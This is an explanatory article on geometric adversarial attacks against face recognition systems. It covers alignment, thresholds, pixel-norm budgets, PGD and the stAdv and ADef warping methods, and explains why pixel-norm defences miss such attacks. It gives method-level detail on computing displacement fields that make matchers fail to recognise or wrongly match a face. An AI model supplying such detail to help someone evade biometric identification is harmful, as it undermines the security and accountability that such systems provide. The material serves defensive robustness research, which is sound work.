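# Geometric adversarial attacks on face recognition and why pixel-norm defences miss them

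## How face recognition compares faces, and what an adversarial example is

Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. It converts each face into a list of numbers, compares the two lists, and reports a match if the resulting score is high enough. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered to make this decision wrong, although a human viewer still sees the same person. Most adversarial faces contain faint, specially computed noise spread across the image. Geometric attacks instead use a warp, which moves parts of the image to new positions without adding noise. For example, a warp might shift the corner of an eye slightly outwards or narrow a cheek. Many defences against adversarial examples assume a limit on how much pixel values can change, but pixel change is a poor measure of a warp.

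### From photograph to score

When someone uploads a photo to a face search service, the photo first goes through a face detector. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) identifies two neural networks, MTCNN and RetinaFace, as the leading detectors. Each draws a box around the face and locates five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

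Next comes alignment. The software looks for one rotation, one scaling and one shift that together bring the five landmarks as close as possible to five fixed positions in a standard template. If $p_i$ are the landmarks in the photograph and $q_i$ their places in the template, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\lVert sRp_i+t-q_i\rVert^2$$

over the scale $s$, the rotation $R$ and the shift $t$. That leaves four adjustable numbers (an angle, a scale and two for the shift) to fit ten coordinates, so the landmarks rarely land exactly on the template. A long nose is still long after alignment, and for the same reason alignment can undo only the part of a warp that amounts to a rotation, scaling or shift. The step is worth its trouble. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of Google's FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older benchmark, which means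 it removed two-thirds of the errors.

The software then cuts out a square, usually 112 by 112 pixels, and discards the rest. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) rebuilt this pipeline to re-test published attacks and found that the crop kept about 61% of the area of their test portraits. Changes an attacker makes to the other 39% never reach the recognition network.

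That network maps the crop to an embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for the face. The matcher in *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian benchmark, is typical: a 50-layer network that takes pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to between −1 and 1 and returns 512 numbers. Its training used the ArcFace loss, which pulls embeddings of one person together and forces an extra angle between those of different people. Two faces are similar to the degree that their embeddings point the same way, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

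$$\cos(e_1,e_2)=\frac{e_1\cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, which is roughly where unrelated faces fall.

Almost every current matcher follows this recipe, according to Hurtik and Sochor (2026) in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*. They rely on four matchers with quite different internal designs. ArcFace is a convolutional network and still the standard open baseline, LVFace is a vision transformer, TopoFR tries to preserve the overall shape of the data in the embedding, and EdgeFace has only about 1.8 million parameters so it can run on small devices. All four take an aligned crop and return a vector. The leading algorithms now differ little in accuracy. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, describes them as converging on the established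 verification benchmarks, with competition moving to matters such as difficult capture conditions.

### Turning a score into a decision

Whether a score of 0.35 counts as a match depends on the threshold. NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition algorithms, describes the threshold as the system owner's way of implementing a policy. Owners usually express that policy as a false accept rate (FAR), the share of pairs of different people that the matcher accepts as the same person.

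Some made-up numbers show how the tolerated false accept rate (FAR) sets the threshold. Suppose a system scores 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people, and the highest score is 0.41, the second 0.37, the tenth 0.29 and the eleventh 0.28. A FAR of 1% allows ten of these pairs to match, so the threshold is 0.29. A FAR of 0.1% allows only one, so the threshold rises to 0.41. Now suppose the system scores 1,000 pairs that do show the same person, and 8 fall below 0.29 and 30 fall below 0.41. These are rightful users whom the system turns away, and the stricter threshold nearly quadruples their number. It also makes recognition easier to avoid, because an altered photograph that scores 0.35 against another image of the same person matches at a threshold of 0.29 but not at 0.41.

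Parlayıcı and colleagues set each network's threshold using 500 unaltered portraits, which form 124,750 pairs, and took the score that 1% of the pairs exceed. The threshold was 0.179 for a network called IR152 and 0.467 for FaceNet, so a score of 0.3 is a match on IR152 but not on FaceNet. The threshold also depends on the input. When they skipped alignment and shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, the threshold for a third network, MobileFace, rose from 0.288 to 0.402, because photographs of strangers have background and framing in common. Yet ten of the thirteen published privacy methods in their survey used the same table of thresholds from 2021. On whole photographs, those thresholds falsely match 2.3% to 5.4% of strangers, rather than the 1% that the papers state.

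Real deployments set stricter limits than 1%. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate (in effect the FAR) of one in 10,000 or better, at one fixed threshold for all demographic groups, and recommend that the system reject fewer than 5% of rightful users. To compare error rates across demographic groups, NIST used a threshold that had falsely matched 3 in 100,000 mugshot pairs of different people. Measuring rates this low takes a lot of data. For some of their tests, Hurtik and Sochor had only 3,375 pairs of different people, which would produce about a third of a false match on average at a rate of one in 10,000, and they declined to give an estimate.

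A system can meet the NIST figure and still be fooled by an attack, because the requirement covers "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face without trying to pass as someone else. The guidelines state that the rate does not account for active impersonation.

### Closed sets and open sets

The procedure above is open-set recognition, in which the network compares embeddings of people who were not in its training data. A closed-set classifier has one output for every identity in its training data (10,575 for the widely used CASIA-WebFace collection) and picks the highest. Much of the attack literature developed around closed-set classifiers, and the difference affects how hard an attack is. An attack on a closed-set classifier succeeds as soon as any wrong identity scores even slightly higher than the right one, whereas an open-set system has no competing outputs, so the attack has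 to move the embedding a definite distance.

*AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.36 for ArcFace at a FAR of 0.1%, which is an angle of 69 degrees. If two ordinary photographs of a woman score 0.6, their embeddings are 53 degrees apart, and an attack on one photograph must turn its embedding by at least another 16 degrees to prevent a match. A success rate from a closed-set test is therefore weak evidence about a deployed matcher.

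Deployed systems use the embedding for verification and identification. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks. Identification searches a gallery for the nearest embeddings, so a larger gallery produces more false matches. At one false match per 10,000 comparisons, a search through a million strangers returns about 100 false matches.

### What the attacker wants and has

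Dodging means making a face fail to match its owner. Impersonation means making it match a chosen other person. With $f$ for the network, $x'$ for the altered photograph and $\tau$ for the threshold, dodging needs $\cos(f(x'),f(y))<\tau$ for another photograph $y$ of the same person, and impersonation needs $\cos(f(x'),f(z))\geq\tau$ for a photograph $z$ of the target. (Many papers, Kilany and Mahfouz's survey among them, call dodging "obfuscation".)

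An attack that succeeds at impersonation may still fail at dodging. For example, if two people's embeddings are at right angles, an embedding halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. This is far above the threshold of 0.36, so it matches both people. A threshold that is too low also makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested AMT-GAN, an attack that hides its changes in synthetic make-up, and its impersonation rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% when they corrected only the threshold.

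Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can access. In a white-box attack, they have the network's parameters and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. In a black-box attack, they have only the network's outputs, or nothing at all. An attacker with outputs can query the system repeatedly, but this is slow. Deb and colleagues note that one well-known method needs at least 1,000 queries per face, while a login system that follows the NIST guidelines locks the face option after 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if it also checks for masks and printed photographs. An attacker without outputs computes the image on a substitute network and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real network. Deb and colleagues add a "semi-whitebox" case, in which the attacker trains an image generator once against a known network and then produces altered faces without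 any access to that network.

### Measuring a change in pixel values

Deb and colleagues put two conditions on an adversarial face: the matcher gets it wrong, and the change is small enough that people do not notice. For added noise the second condition has a standard form. Write the altered image as $x'=x+\delta$, where $\delta$ lists the change in every pixel value, and keep some norm of $\delta$ below a budget $\varepsilon$. Two norms dominate:

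$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any colour value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which means each colour value in a pixel can go up or down by at most 8 levels on the common 0 to 255 scale, or about 3% of the range.

The L2 and L∞ norms can rank the same two altered images in opposite order. A 112 by 112 crop has 37,632 colour values. If all of them change by the full 8/255, the L2 norm is about 6.1, and the picture looks nearly the same. If a single value changes from zero to full brightness, the L2 norm is only 1, but the L∞ norm is about 32 times the 8/255 budget. Both norms are convenient approximations of how much change a person sees, and they work tolerably well as long as the change is noise.

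### Computing the noise

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x)\big)$$

$J$ is a loss that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and its gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that increases the loss. Taking the sign keeps only that direction, so every value moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. Each move has a tiny effect, but there are tens of thousands of them, and they all increase the loss.

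In the original method, $J$ is a classification loss over a fixed list of names, which a deployed matcher does not have. Deb and colleagues instead use one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. If both embeddings come from the same photograph, this loss starts at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the attacker needs a second photograph of the person or a small random change to begin with. For impersonation, $J$ is the similarity to the target.

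Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$ and, after each one, pulls the image back inside the budget:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k))\big)$$

$\Pi_\varepsilon$ resets any pixel value that differs from the original photograph by more than $\varepsilon$ to the nearest permitted value. A common choice is ten steps of 2/255 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Repeating the step helps because the gradient changes as the image changes. On one portrait that Deb and colleagues show, FGSM lowered the ArcFace score to 0.27 and PGD lowered it to 0.12, both below the 0.36 needed for a match, but the PGD noise was easier to see.

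The budget an attacker needs depends heavily on their access to the network. Parlayıcı and colleagues took noise from an attack related to PGD and tested it on networks other than those used to compute it. On whole, unaligned photographs, it hid 3.2% of faces at 8/255, 59.6% at 16/255 and 96.3% at 32/255. With detection and alignment in place, those figures drop to roughly 0.5%, 37% and 91%, mainly because the aligned crop samples the photograph at different points and this noise depends on the exact sampling grid. White-box attacks on undefended networks need far smaller budgets, which is why 8/255 counts as a serious test of a defence.

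### Adversarial training

The most common defence trains the network on adversarial examples generated along the way. Madry and colleagues, who also gave PGD its standard form, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\varepsilon}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted noise that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible for a training photograph $x$ of person $y$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce that worst-case loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate the solution. With ten steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in normal training.

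Kilany and Mahfouz report that adversarial fine-tuning has made matchers such as ArcFace more robust but often less accurate on unaltered faces, because it distorts the embedding space. They also caution that a network trained this way remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack. This is likely because the constraint under the inner maximum in the formula defines every change the network trains on. The same limitation applies to any pixel-norm defence, meaning one trained, tuned or proved for changes whose pixel norm stays under a set budget.

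In a landmark or warping attack, the attacker chooses a displacement field, which is a list of small shifts, instead of a $\delta$ to add to the pixel values. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly different place in the old one. The attacker limits how far things move, not how much brightness changes, so a shift too small to notice can change pixel values by more than an 8/255 budget allows wherever it crosses a sharp edge.

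## Why a small warp is a large change in pixel values

If $x(p)$ is the colour at position $p$ in the original photograph, and $d(p)$ is the shift that the displacement field gives for that position, the warped image is

$$x'(p)=x\big(p+d(p)\big)$$

The shift $d$ points from a pixel in the new image back to the source of its value, so moving an eyebrow one pixel to the right requires a $d$ of one pixel to the left. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, use this convention for stAdv, an attack with a separate shift for every pixel. The convention gives each new pixel exactly one value, whereas moving the old pixels forwards would leave gaps where the image stretches and overlaps where it shrinks. The three colour channels move together, so on a 112 by 112 crop the attacker chooses 25,088 numbers, two per pixel, compared with 37,632 for added noise.

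### Reading a value between pixels

Most shifts are fractions of a pixel, so $p+d(p)$ usually falls between pixel centres. Bilinear interpolation supplies a value there by averaging the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the nearer ones. At position $(u,v)$, with $N$ for the four neighbours, it gives

$$x(u,v)=\sum_{q\in N}x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)\,(1-|v-v_q|)$$

For a point a quarter of a pixel to the right of a pixel centre and half a pixel below it, that pixel and the one beneath it get a weight of 0.375 each, and the two pixels to their right get 0.125 each. The weights always add up to 1, so the result stays within the range of the four pixel values. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) notes that a warp therefore always produces a valid image, whereas added noise can push a value below black or above white. The averaging softens fine detail a little, most of all at half-pixel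 shifts.

Interpolation also lets an attacker use gradients, because the value between two neighbouring pixels in a row changes at a constant rate, equal to the right pixel minus the left one. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) derives the gradients of the interpolation formula for networks that learn to crop or straighten their own input. An attacker can therefore trace the loss back through the recognition network to the pixel values, then to the shifts, and improve the shifts step by step, much as PGD improves noise.

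At whole-pixel positions, the slope on the left differs from the slope on the right, so the software has to pick a usable value (a "sub-gradient"). Every pixel of an unwarped image sits at such a position. *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) describes the gradients from bilinear sampling as poor in general. This makes sense because each gradient depends on at most four pixels and contains no information about an edge three pixels away.

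### Where the pixel values change

For a small shift, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $x(p+d(p))\approx x(p)+\nabla x(p)\cdot d(p)$, and so

$$x'(p)-x(p)\approx\nabla x(p)\cdot d(p)$$

Here $\nabla x(p)$ is the image gradient, which measures how steeply the brightness changes around $p$ and in which direction. It is close to zero on an evenly lit cheek, where a shift changes almost nothing, and large at a hairline or the rim of an iris. The direction of the shift also matters, because sliding pixels along a straight edge leaves the image unchanged and only movement across the edge alters it.

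If a sharp edge separates a brightness of 0.2 from a brightness of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, a one-pixel shift across the edge changes the pixel beside it by 0.6. This is about 19 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). With bilinear interpolation, the change here is proportional to the shift. The largest shift that stays within the budget is therefore about 0.05 of a pixel (0.031/0.6), which is less than 1/2000 of the width of a 112-pixel crop.

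A softer edge can shift further within the budget. If the same rise from 0.2 to 0.8 takes four pixels, the slope is 0.15 per pixel and the edge can shift by about 0.2 of a pixel. Skin whose brightness changes by 0.005 per pixel can shift by six pixels. But the L∞ norm is the largest change anywhere in the image, so the sharpest edge that moves determines the norm for the whole face.

Measurements of real attacks are consistent with this. ADef searches for small displacement fields that make a classifier give a wrong answer. On ImageNet photographs, the largest shift in each image averaged 0.60 of a pixel for one network and 0.56 for another. The average L∞ changes were 0.20 and 0.19, more than six times the 8/255 budget. On handwritten digits, which are nearly pure black and white, the largest shifts averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels and the L∞ changes about 0.75. The digit shifts are also much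 larger relative to image size, since 1.2 pixels is about 4% of the width of a 28-pixel digit image, while 0.6 of a pixel is 0.2% of the width of a 299-pixel photograph.

The image gradient also affects where an attack moves things. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss of shifting one pixel is the network's sensitivity to that pixel's value multiplied by the image gradient at that point. Alaifari and colleagues note that their fields concentrate on edges for this reason. Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, turn the same chain rule into a bound. To first order, a warp changes the loss $L$ by at most

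$$|\Delta L|\leq\lVert\nabla_d L\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\leq C\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert$$

where $\nabla_d L$ is the sensitivity of the loss to shifts, $\nabla_x L$ is its sensitivity to pixel values, and $C$ is the fastest rate, over all images, at which interpolation turns shifts into pixel changes. A defence that makes a network less sensitive to pixel values therefore lowers a ceiling on the harm from warps as well. The ceiling is a loose one, because $C$ has to cover the sharpest edges possible.

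### How the L2 norm compares

The gap between warps and noise is much smaller in the L2 norm. Suppose the edge between 0.2 and 0.8 is 40 pixels long and appears in all three colour channels. Shifting it by one pixel changes 120 values by 0.6 each, for an L2 norm of $0.6\sqrt{120}\approx 6.6$. Noise that changes every value in a 112 by 112 crop by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of 6.1. The two are nearly equal in L2, although the shifted edge is 19 times larger in L∞.

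A warp that moves most of a face crosses far more than 40 pixels of edge, and the L2 norm grows with the square root of the edge length. With 160 pixels of equally sharp edge, the norm would be about 13. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two 32 by 32 pixel photographs of animals after a slight rotation and shift. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed. The L2 norm was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ norm was at least 0.87 out of 1.

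### What a pixel budget leaves out and lets in

Warping an image $x$ into $x'$ is equivalent to adding the noise $\delta=x'-x$. A pixel-norm defence applies to the warp only if $\delta$ falls inside the norm ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget.

Many warps that people overlook exceed the L∞ budget. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people side-by-side pairs of 256 by 256 crops, with one crop shifted by zero to nine pixels, and asked whether the two were the same. Although the participants knew that there might be a shift, they judged 80.7% of the pairs with a one-pixel shift to be the same, compared with 93.3% of the identical pairs. The figure fell to 56.0% at two pixels and 10.0% at nine. One pixel in 256 corresponds to 0.44 of a pixel on a 112-pixel face crop, which is enough to change pixel values at the edge in the example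 by about eight times the L∞ budget.

Those shifts were uniform, but an attack bends the image unevenly. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, ran a similar comparison with stAdv images and no time limit. Their 77 participants judged 50.5% of the warped images to be the same as the original, against 87.0% for identical pairs. When the researchers warped only the colour and left the brightness in place, the figure rose to 77.5%, which suggests that displaced brightness edges are much of what people notice. In most real uses nobody has the original to compare, so these figures probably overstate how often people would notice a warp.

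It is less clear how badly pixel norms fail in the other direction, where two images are close in the norm but look different. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) accept that two images look alike when they are close enough in some pixel norm. They dispute only the converse, that images that look alike must be close in the norm. Sharif and colleagues tested whether the budgets in use are small enough to keep images looking alike. In two online studies with 99 participants each, people sorted 32 by 32 photographs into ten categories such as cat or truck. Images altered within an L∞ budget of 0.1 to mislead both people and networks reduced people's accuracy from 91% to 36%. With an L2 change of 6, accuracy fell from 93% to 57%.

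Those budgets are large for such small images (0.1 is about three times 8/255), and the researchers concede that a lower threshold might never fool a person. The result therefore does not show that 8/255 noise can disguise a face. A visible change can still have a small L2 norm, though. On a 112 by 112 crop, turning a block of three by four pixels from black to white has an L2 norm of 6.0, slightly less than the faint full-budget noise, and it would look like a white spot on the pupil. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the removal of an important edge as another example.

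Enlarging the norm ball to include warps that people overlook would also let in changes that anyone can see. A one-pixel shift of the example edge requires an L∞ budget of 0.6, but at any budget of 0.5 or more, the ball around every photograph contains a plain grey rectangle, from which no network can recognise a person.

### Measuring the shift itself

The obvious alternative is to limit how far things move. Alaifari and colleagues use the largest displacement anywhere in the field,

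$$\lVert d\rVert_T=\max_p\lVert d(p)\rVert_2$$

and count an attack on ImageNet photographs as successful only if this is at most three pixels. The limit is easy to interpret, but it describes the field and not the picture. As they remark, two fields of different size can produce the same image. A field that stirs the pixels of a blank wall by three pixels has a size of 3 and no visible effect.

For faces, Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces*, measure only the landmarks. With $k$ landmarks and a shift of $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$ for each, the size of the warp is

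$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\Delta u_i^2+\Delta v_i^2\big)$$

One objection to pixel norms is that a small rotation, shift or change of scale alters them drastically. Mean squared landmark displacement, an alternative measure, has a milder form of the same fault. Moving all 68 of a face's landmarks two pixels to the right gives a score of 4, even though alignment would undo the move completely. Moving a single landmark ten pixels gives a score of only about 1.5 (100/68), although it could visibly distort the face.

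The smoothness penalty in stAdv handles that case better because it compares the shifts of adjacent pixels. The penalty is zero for a uniform shift of any size and large when a landmark is dragged away from its surroundings. But it still penalises rotation and scaling, since a turn of 3 degrees or an enlargement of 5% makes the shifts of neighbouring pixels differ by about 0.05 of a pixel across the whole image.

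One way around this problem is to imitate a face matcher's alignment step by finding the rotation, scaling and shift that best undo the warp, and measuring only the displacement that remains. Both the uniform shift and the 3-degree turn would then score close to zero. The score would also better reflect the change that reaches the recognition network.

### Measuring how similar two pictures look

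Other measures try to predict human judgement from the two images alone. The most common is structural similarity (SSIM). Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, use it to compare each altered face $x'$ with the original $x$. It is the product of two terms, one for brightness and one for structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2mm'+c_1}{m^2+m'^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(x,x')+c_2}{v+v'+c_2}$$

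Here $m$ and $m'$ are the mean brightnesses of the two images, $v$ and $v'$ their variances, $\operatorname{cov}(x,x')$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and the minimum is −1. The covariance pairs each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other image, which makes SSIM very sensitive to shifts. An extreme case is a pattern of one-pixel stripes that alternate between 0.2 and 0.8, a crude stand-in for fine hair. After a one-pixel shift, every light stripe lies where a dark one was, the covariance changes sign, and SSIM falls from 1 to about −0.99.

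SSIM is also a poor guide to identity. One of the slightly rotated and shifted animal photographs that Sharif and colleagues examined scored only 0.36. A portrait of Judi Dench with Daniel Craig's face swapped in scored 0.95 against the original, higher than the same portrait with some uniform noise (0.87).

This affects published comparisons of attacks on faces. In the *AdvFaces* tests, faces from GFLM, the grouped version of the landmark attack by Dabouei and colleagues, had an average SSIM of 0.82, against 0.95 for the paper's own method, which adds noise to selected regions. In their later work on AdvBiom, Deb and colleagues attribute the low score to the geometric warping. They are probably right, but then part of the gap comes from how SSIM scores displacement, and that part is weak evidence that the warped faces look worse. The warps still scored far above the two standard noise attacks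 in the same test, PGD at 0.29 and FGSM at 0.25.

Learned measures are less sensitive to small shifts. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both images through a neural network, compares the internal features at several depths, and combines the differences using weights fitted to human judgements. A higher value means the images are less alike. Ghildyal and Liu tested it on a collection that has two distorted versions of each reference image. They shifted both versions sideways and counted how often a measure reversed its ranking of which was closer to the reference. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, instead moved the reference image by 5% of its width and checked how well each measure still agreed with human quality scores. The table also includes DISTS, which Ding, Ma and colleagues developed, and PIM, from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic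 Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020).

| Measure | Rankings reversed, 1-pixel shift | Rankings reversed, 3-pixel shift | Correlation with human scores, no shift | Correlation with human scores, 5% shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 12.3% | 28.8% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 32.7% | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| LPIPS | 6.8% | 9.7% | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| DISTS | 5.6% | 10.1% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PIM | 1.6% | 4.4% | not tested | not tested |

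The correlations in the L2 row are for PSNR, a rescaled form of the squared L2 norm. The reversal rates are for images 64 pixels wide. At 256 pixels, a one-pixel shift reverses 3.6% of rankings for L2, 3.2% for SSIM and 2.8% for LPIPS, so LPIPS has a clear advantage at this size only for larger shifts. Ding and colleagues assumed that a modest shift leaves perceived quality unchanged and did not collect new human scores for the shifted images. The assumption is reasonable, but a 5% shift is about 13 pixels on a 256-pixel image, and most people would notice it in a side-by-side comparison.

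LPIPS still penalises harmless shifts because the features in a convolutional network move with the image, so features compared at fixed positions differ. The network also skips positions as it shrinks the image, so a small shift changes which details survive. Ghildyal and Liu blurred the features before each reduction and made other changes to the network, which together cut reversals after a one-pixel shift from 2.9% to 0.6% on the larger images, with almost no loss of agreement with people. PIM probably tolerates shifts partly because it was trained on neighbouring video frames, which often differ by small movements.

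LPIPS scores actual warp attacks well below ordinary noise attacks. On small photographs, Aydin and colleagues measured an average LPIPS of 0.021 for stAdv, 0.118 for PGD and 0.006 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the least noise that will work. LPIPS can therefore compare warps and noise on one scale, which pixel norms cannot usefully do. However, it is not a secure limit, because *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that noise too faint for people to notice often reverses the results of such measures.

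A measure that tolerates shifts can miss important changes. Ding and colleagues found that GTI-CNN, an earlier measure designed to ignore geometric changes, does so by discarding structure that people notice. Part of the DISTS score compares features averaged over the whole image, and those averages barely change if a nose moves three pixels towards one eye. That movement may be the entire attack, so a low perceptual distance does not show that the face's proportions are intact.

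## Attacks that shift every pixel

A dense warp gives each pixel its own shift, and it must fool the network while keeping the picture natural-looking. The two main methods, stAdv and ADef, date from 2018. Their developers, and most of the researchers who built on them, tested on handwritten digits and photographs of everyday objects. The exception is Dabouei and colleagues, who ran stAdv on photographs from CASIA-WebFace. It fooled a closed-set face classifier on 99.18% of them, at about 27 seconds per image.

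### How stAdv finds a displacement field

stAdv looks for the displacement field $d$ that minimises a sum of two quantities:

$$L_{adv}(d)+\lambda\,L_{flow}(d)$$

The misclassification loss $L_{adv}$ falls as the network gets closer to the wrong answer. The smoothness penalty $L_{flow}$ rises as neighbouring pixels move more differently from one another. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and Xiao and colleagues set it to 0.05 in their main experiments.

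The misclassification loss uses logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives to each class before it converts them to probabilities. If $g_i(x')$ is the logit of class $i$ for the warped image and $t$ is the class the attacker wants, then

$$L_{adv}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}g_i(x')-g_t(x'),\;0\Big)$$

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle has a logit of 9 for "bicycle", its top score, and 4 for "goldfish". The loss for the target "goldfish" is the difference, 5, and it reaches zero when "goldfish" has the highest score. After that, only the smoothness penalty matters, so the optimiser smooths the field until further smoothing would restore the original label.

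The smoothness penalty adds up the differences between the shifts of adjacent pixels:

$$L_{flow}(d)=\sum_p\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}$$

Here $(\Delta u_p,\Delta v_p)$ is the shift of pixel $p$ and $N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to it. If one pixel shifts by (0.5, 0) and its neighbour by (0.2, 0.4), the pair contributes 0.5.

In each round, stAdv warps the image with the current field, runs the network, and computes the two quantities and their gradients with respect to the shifts. An optimiser called L-BFGS then updates all the shifts at once. It uses the last several gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which gives better directions than the latest gradient alone. To choose the step length, it tries a long step and shortens it until the sum of the two quantities falls far enough, running the network again for each trial.

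To dodge a face matcher, an attacker could use $\max(\cos(f(x'),f(y))-\tau,\,0)$ as the misclassification loss, where $\tau$ is the match threshold. The loss reaches zero once the cosine similarity falls to $\tau$.

### What stAdv achieved

Xiao and colleagues had full access to the networks and chose in advance the wrong label they wanted the networks to give. On handwritten digits, stAdv succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of images against three networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against a network with 0.47 million parameters and on 98.84% against one almost a hundred times larger, with 46 million.

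The stAdv attack also warped larger photographs, 299 pixels wide. One showed a mountain bike among other objects, and the attack made the network label it a goldfish, a Maltese dog or a tabby cat. Nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike, and its direction depended on the target label.

In a test of whether people notice the warping, 93 online participants saw original photographs beside their warped versions for two seconds, then chose the image that looked more "visually realistic". They picked the warped image in 47.0% of 2,740 judgements. A rate of 50% would mean they could see no difference in realism.

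That result is weaker than it sounds, because people were asked whether the images looked realistic. When Aydin and colleagues asked whether the two images were the same, people said yes for only about half of the stAdv images. In *SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), more than 20 people could zoom in and spend up to 100 seconds on each image, and they identified over 90% of the stAdv images as altered.

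The 90% figure probably overstates how visible stAdv has to be. Liu and colleagues' stAdv images had an average LPIPS distance of 0.160 from their originals, while Aydin and colleagues measured 0.021 on photographs from the same competition. The two groups' figures for a colour-only warp are much closer (0.014 and 0.009), so Liu and colleagues seem to have run stAdv with settings that distort the image far more than necessary.

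### ADef

In each step, ADef computes the smallest deformation field that would make a rival label score as high as the correct one, assuming that the network's scores change linearly with the shifts. This avoids having to balance two quantities against each other.

Let $m$ be the lead of the correct label over the rival, measured in logits. Let $A(p)$ describe how fast a shift at pixel $p$ would reduce that lead. As before, this is the network's sensitivity to the pixel's value multiplied by the image gradient. Many fields would close the gap, and the smallest in the least-squares sense is

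$$d(p)=\frac{m}{\sum_q\lVert A(q)\rVert^2}\,A(p)$$

For example, suppose the lead is 2 and only three shifts are available, with sensitivities of 1, 2 and 0 per pixel of movement. The squares of the sensitivities sum to 5, so the shifts are 0.4, 0.8 and 0 pixels, with the most movement where it has the most effect. Together they reduce the lead by 0.4 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2, the amount needed.

Alaifari and colleagues then smooth the field with a Gaussian filter, which averages each shift with those around it, and rescale it so that the estimate still closes the gap. Because networks are not linear, one step is seldom enough, so ADef warps the image, recomputes the sensitivities and repeats until the label changes. This took about four steps on ImageNet photographs and four to seven on digits. If the image stops on the boundary between two labels, ADef enlarges the total field by 10% on photographs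 or 20% on digits to push it across.

ADef computes each step from an explicit formula, whereas stAdv searches with L-BFGS. ADef smooths the field with a filter, while stAdv includes a smoothness penalty in its objective. ADef also keeps the shifts themselves small, so it limits a uniform shift of the whole image, which stAdv does not penalise. Only stAdv continues to improve the field after the label has changed.

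ADef changed the label of 99.5% to 99.9% of digits and, with shifts of at most three pixels, 98.9% to 99.8% of ImageNet photographs. According to Alaifari and colleagues, these were the first published success rates for warping attacks on ImageNet. The ImageNet goal was easy because ADef aimed for the label that the network already ranked second, which may be a closely related object. An open-set face matcher has no second-ranked label to aim for. The size of the shift needed depends heavily on the target label. A handwritten 9 needed a largest shift of 0.57 pixels to become a 4 but 2.53 pixels to become a 1.

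Smoothness also has a price. Alaifari and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on one network with wider and wider filters:

| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success rate | Average largest shift (pixels) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.1% | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.77 | 4.0 |
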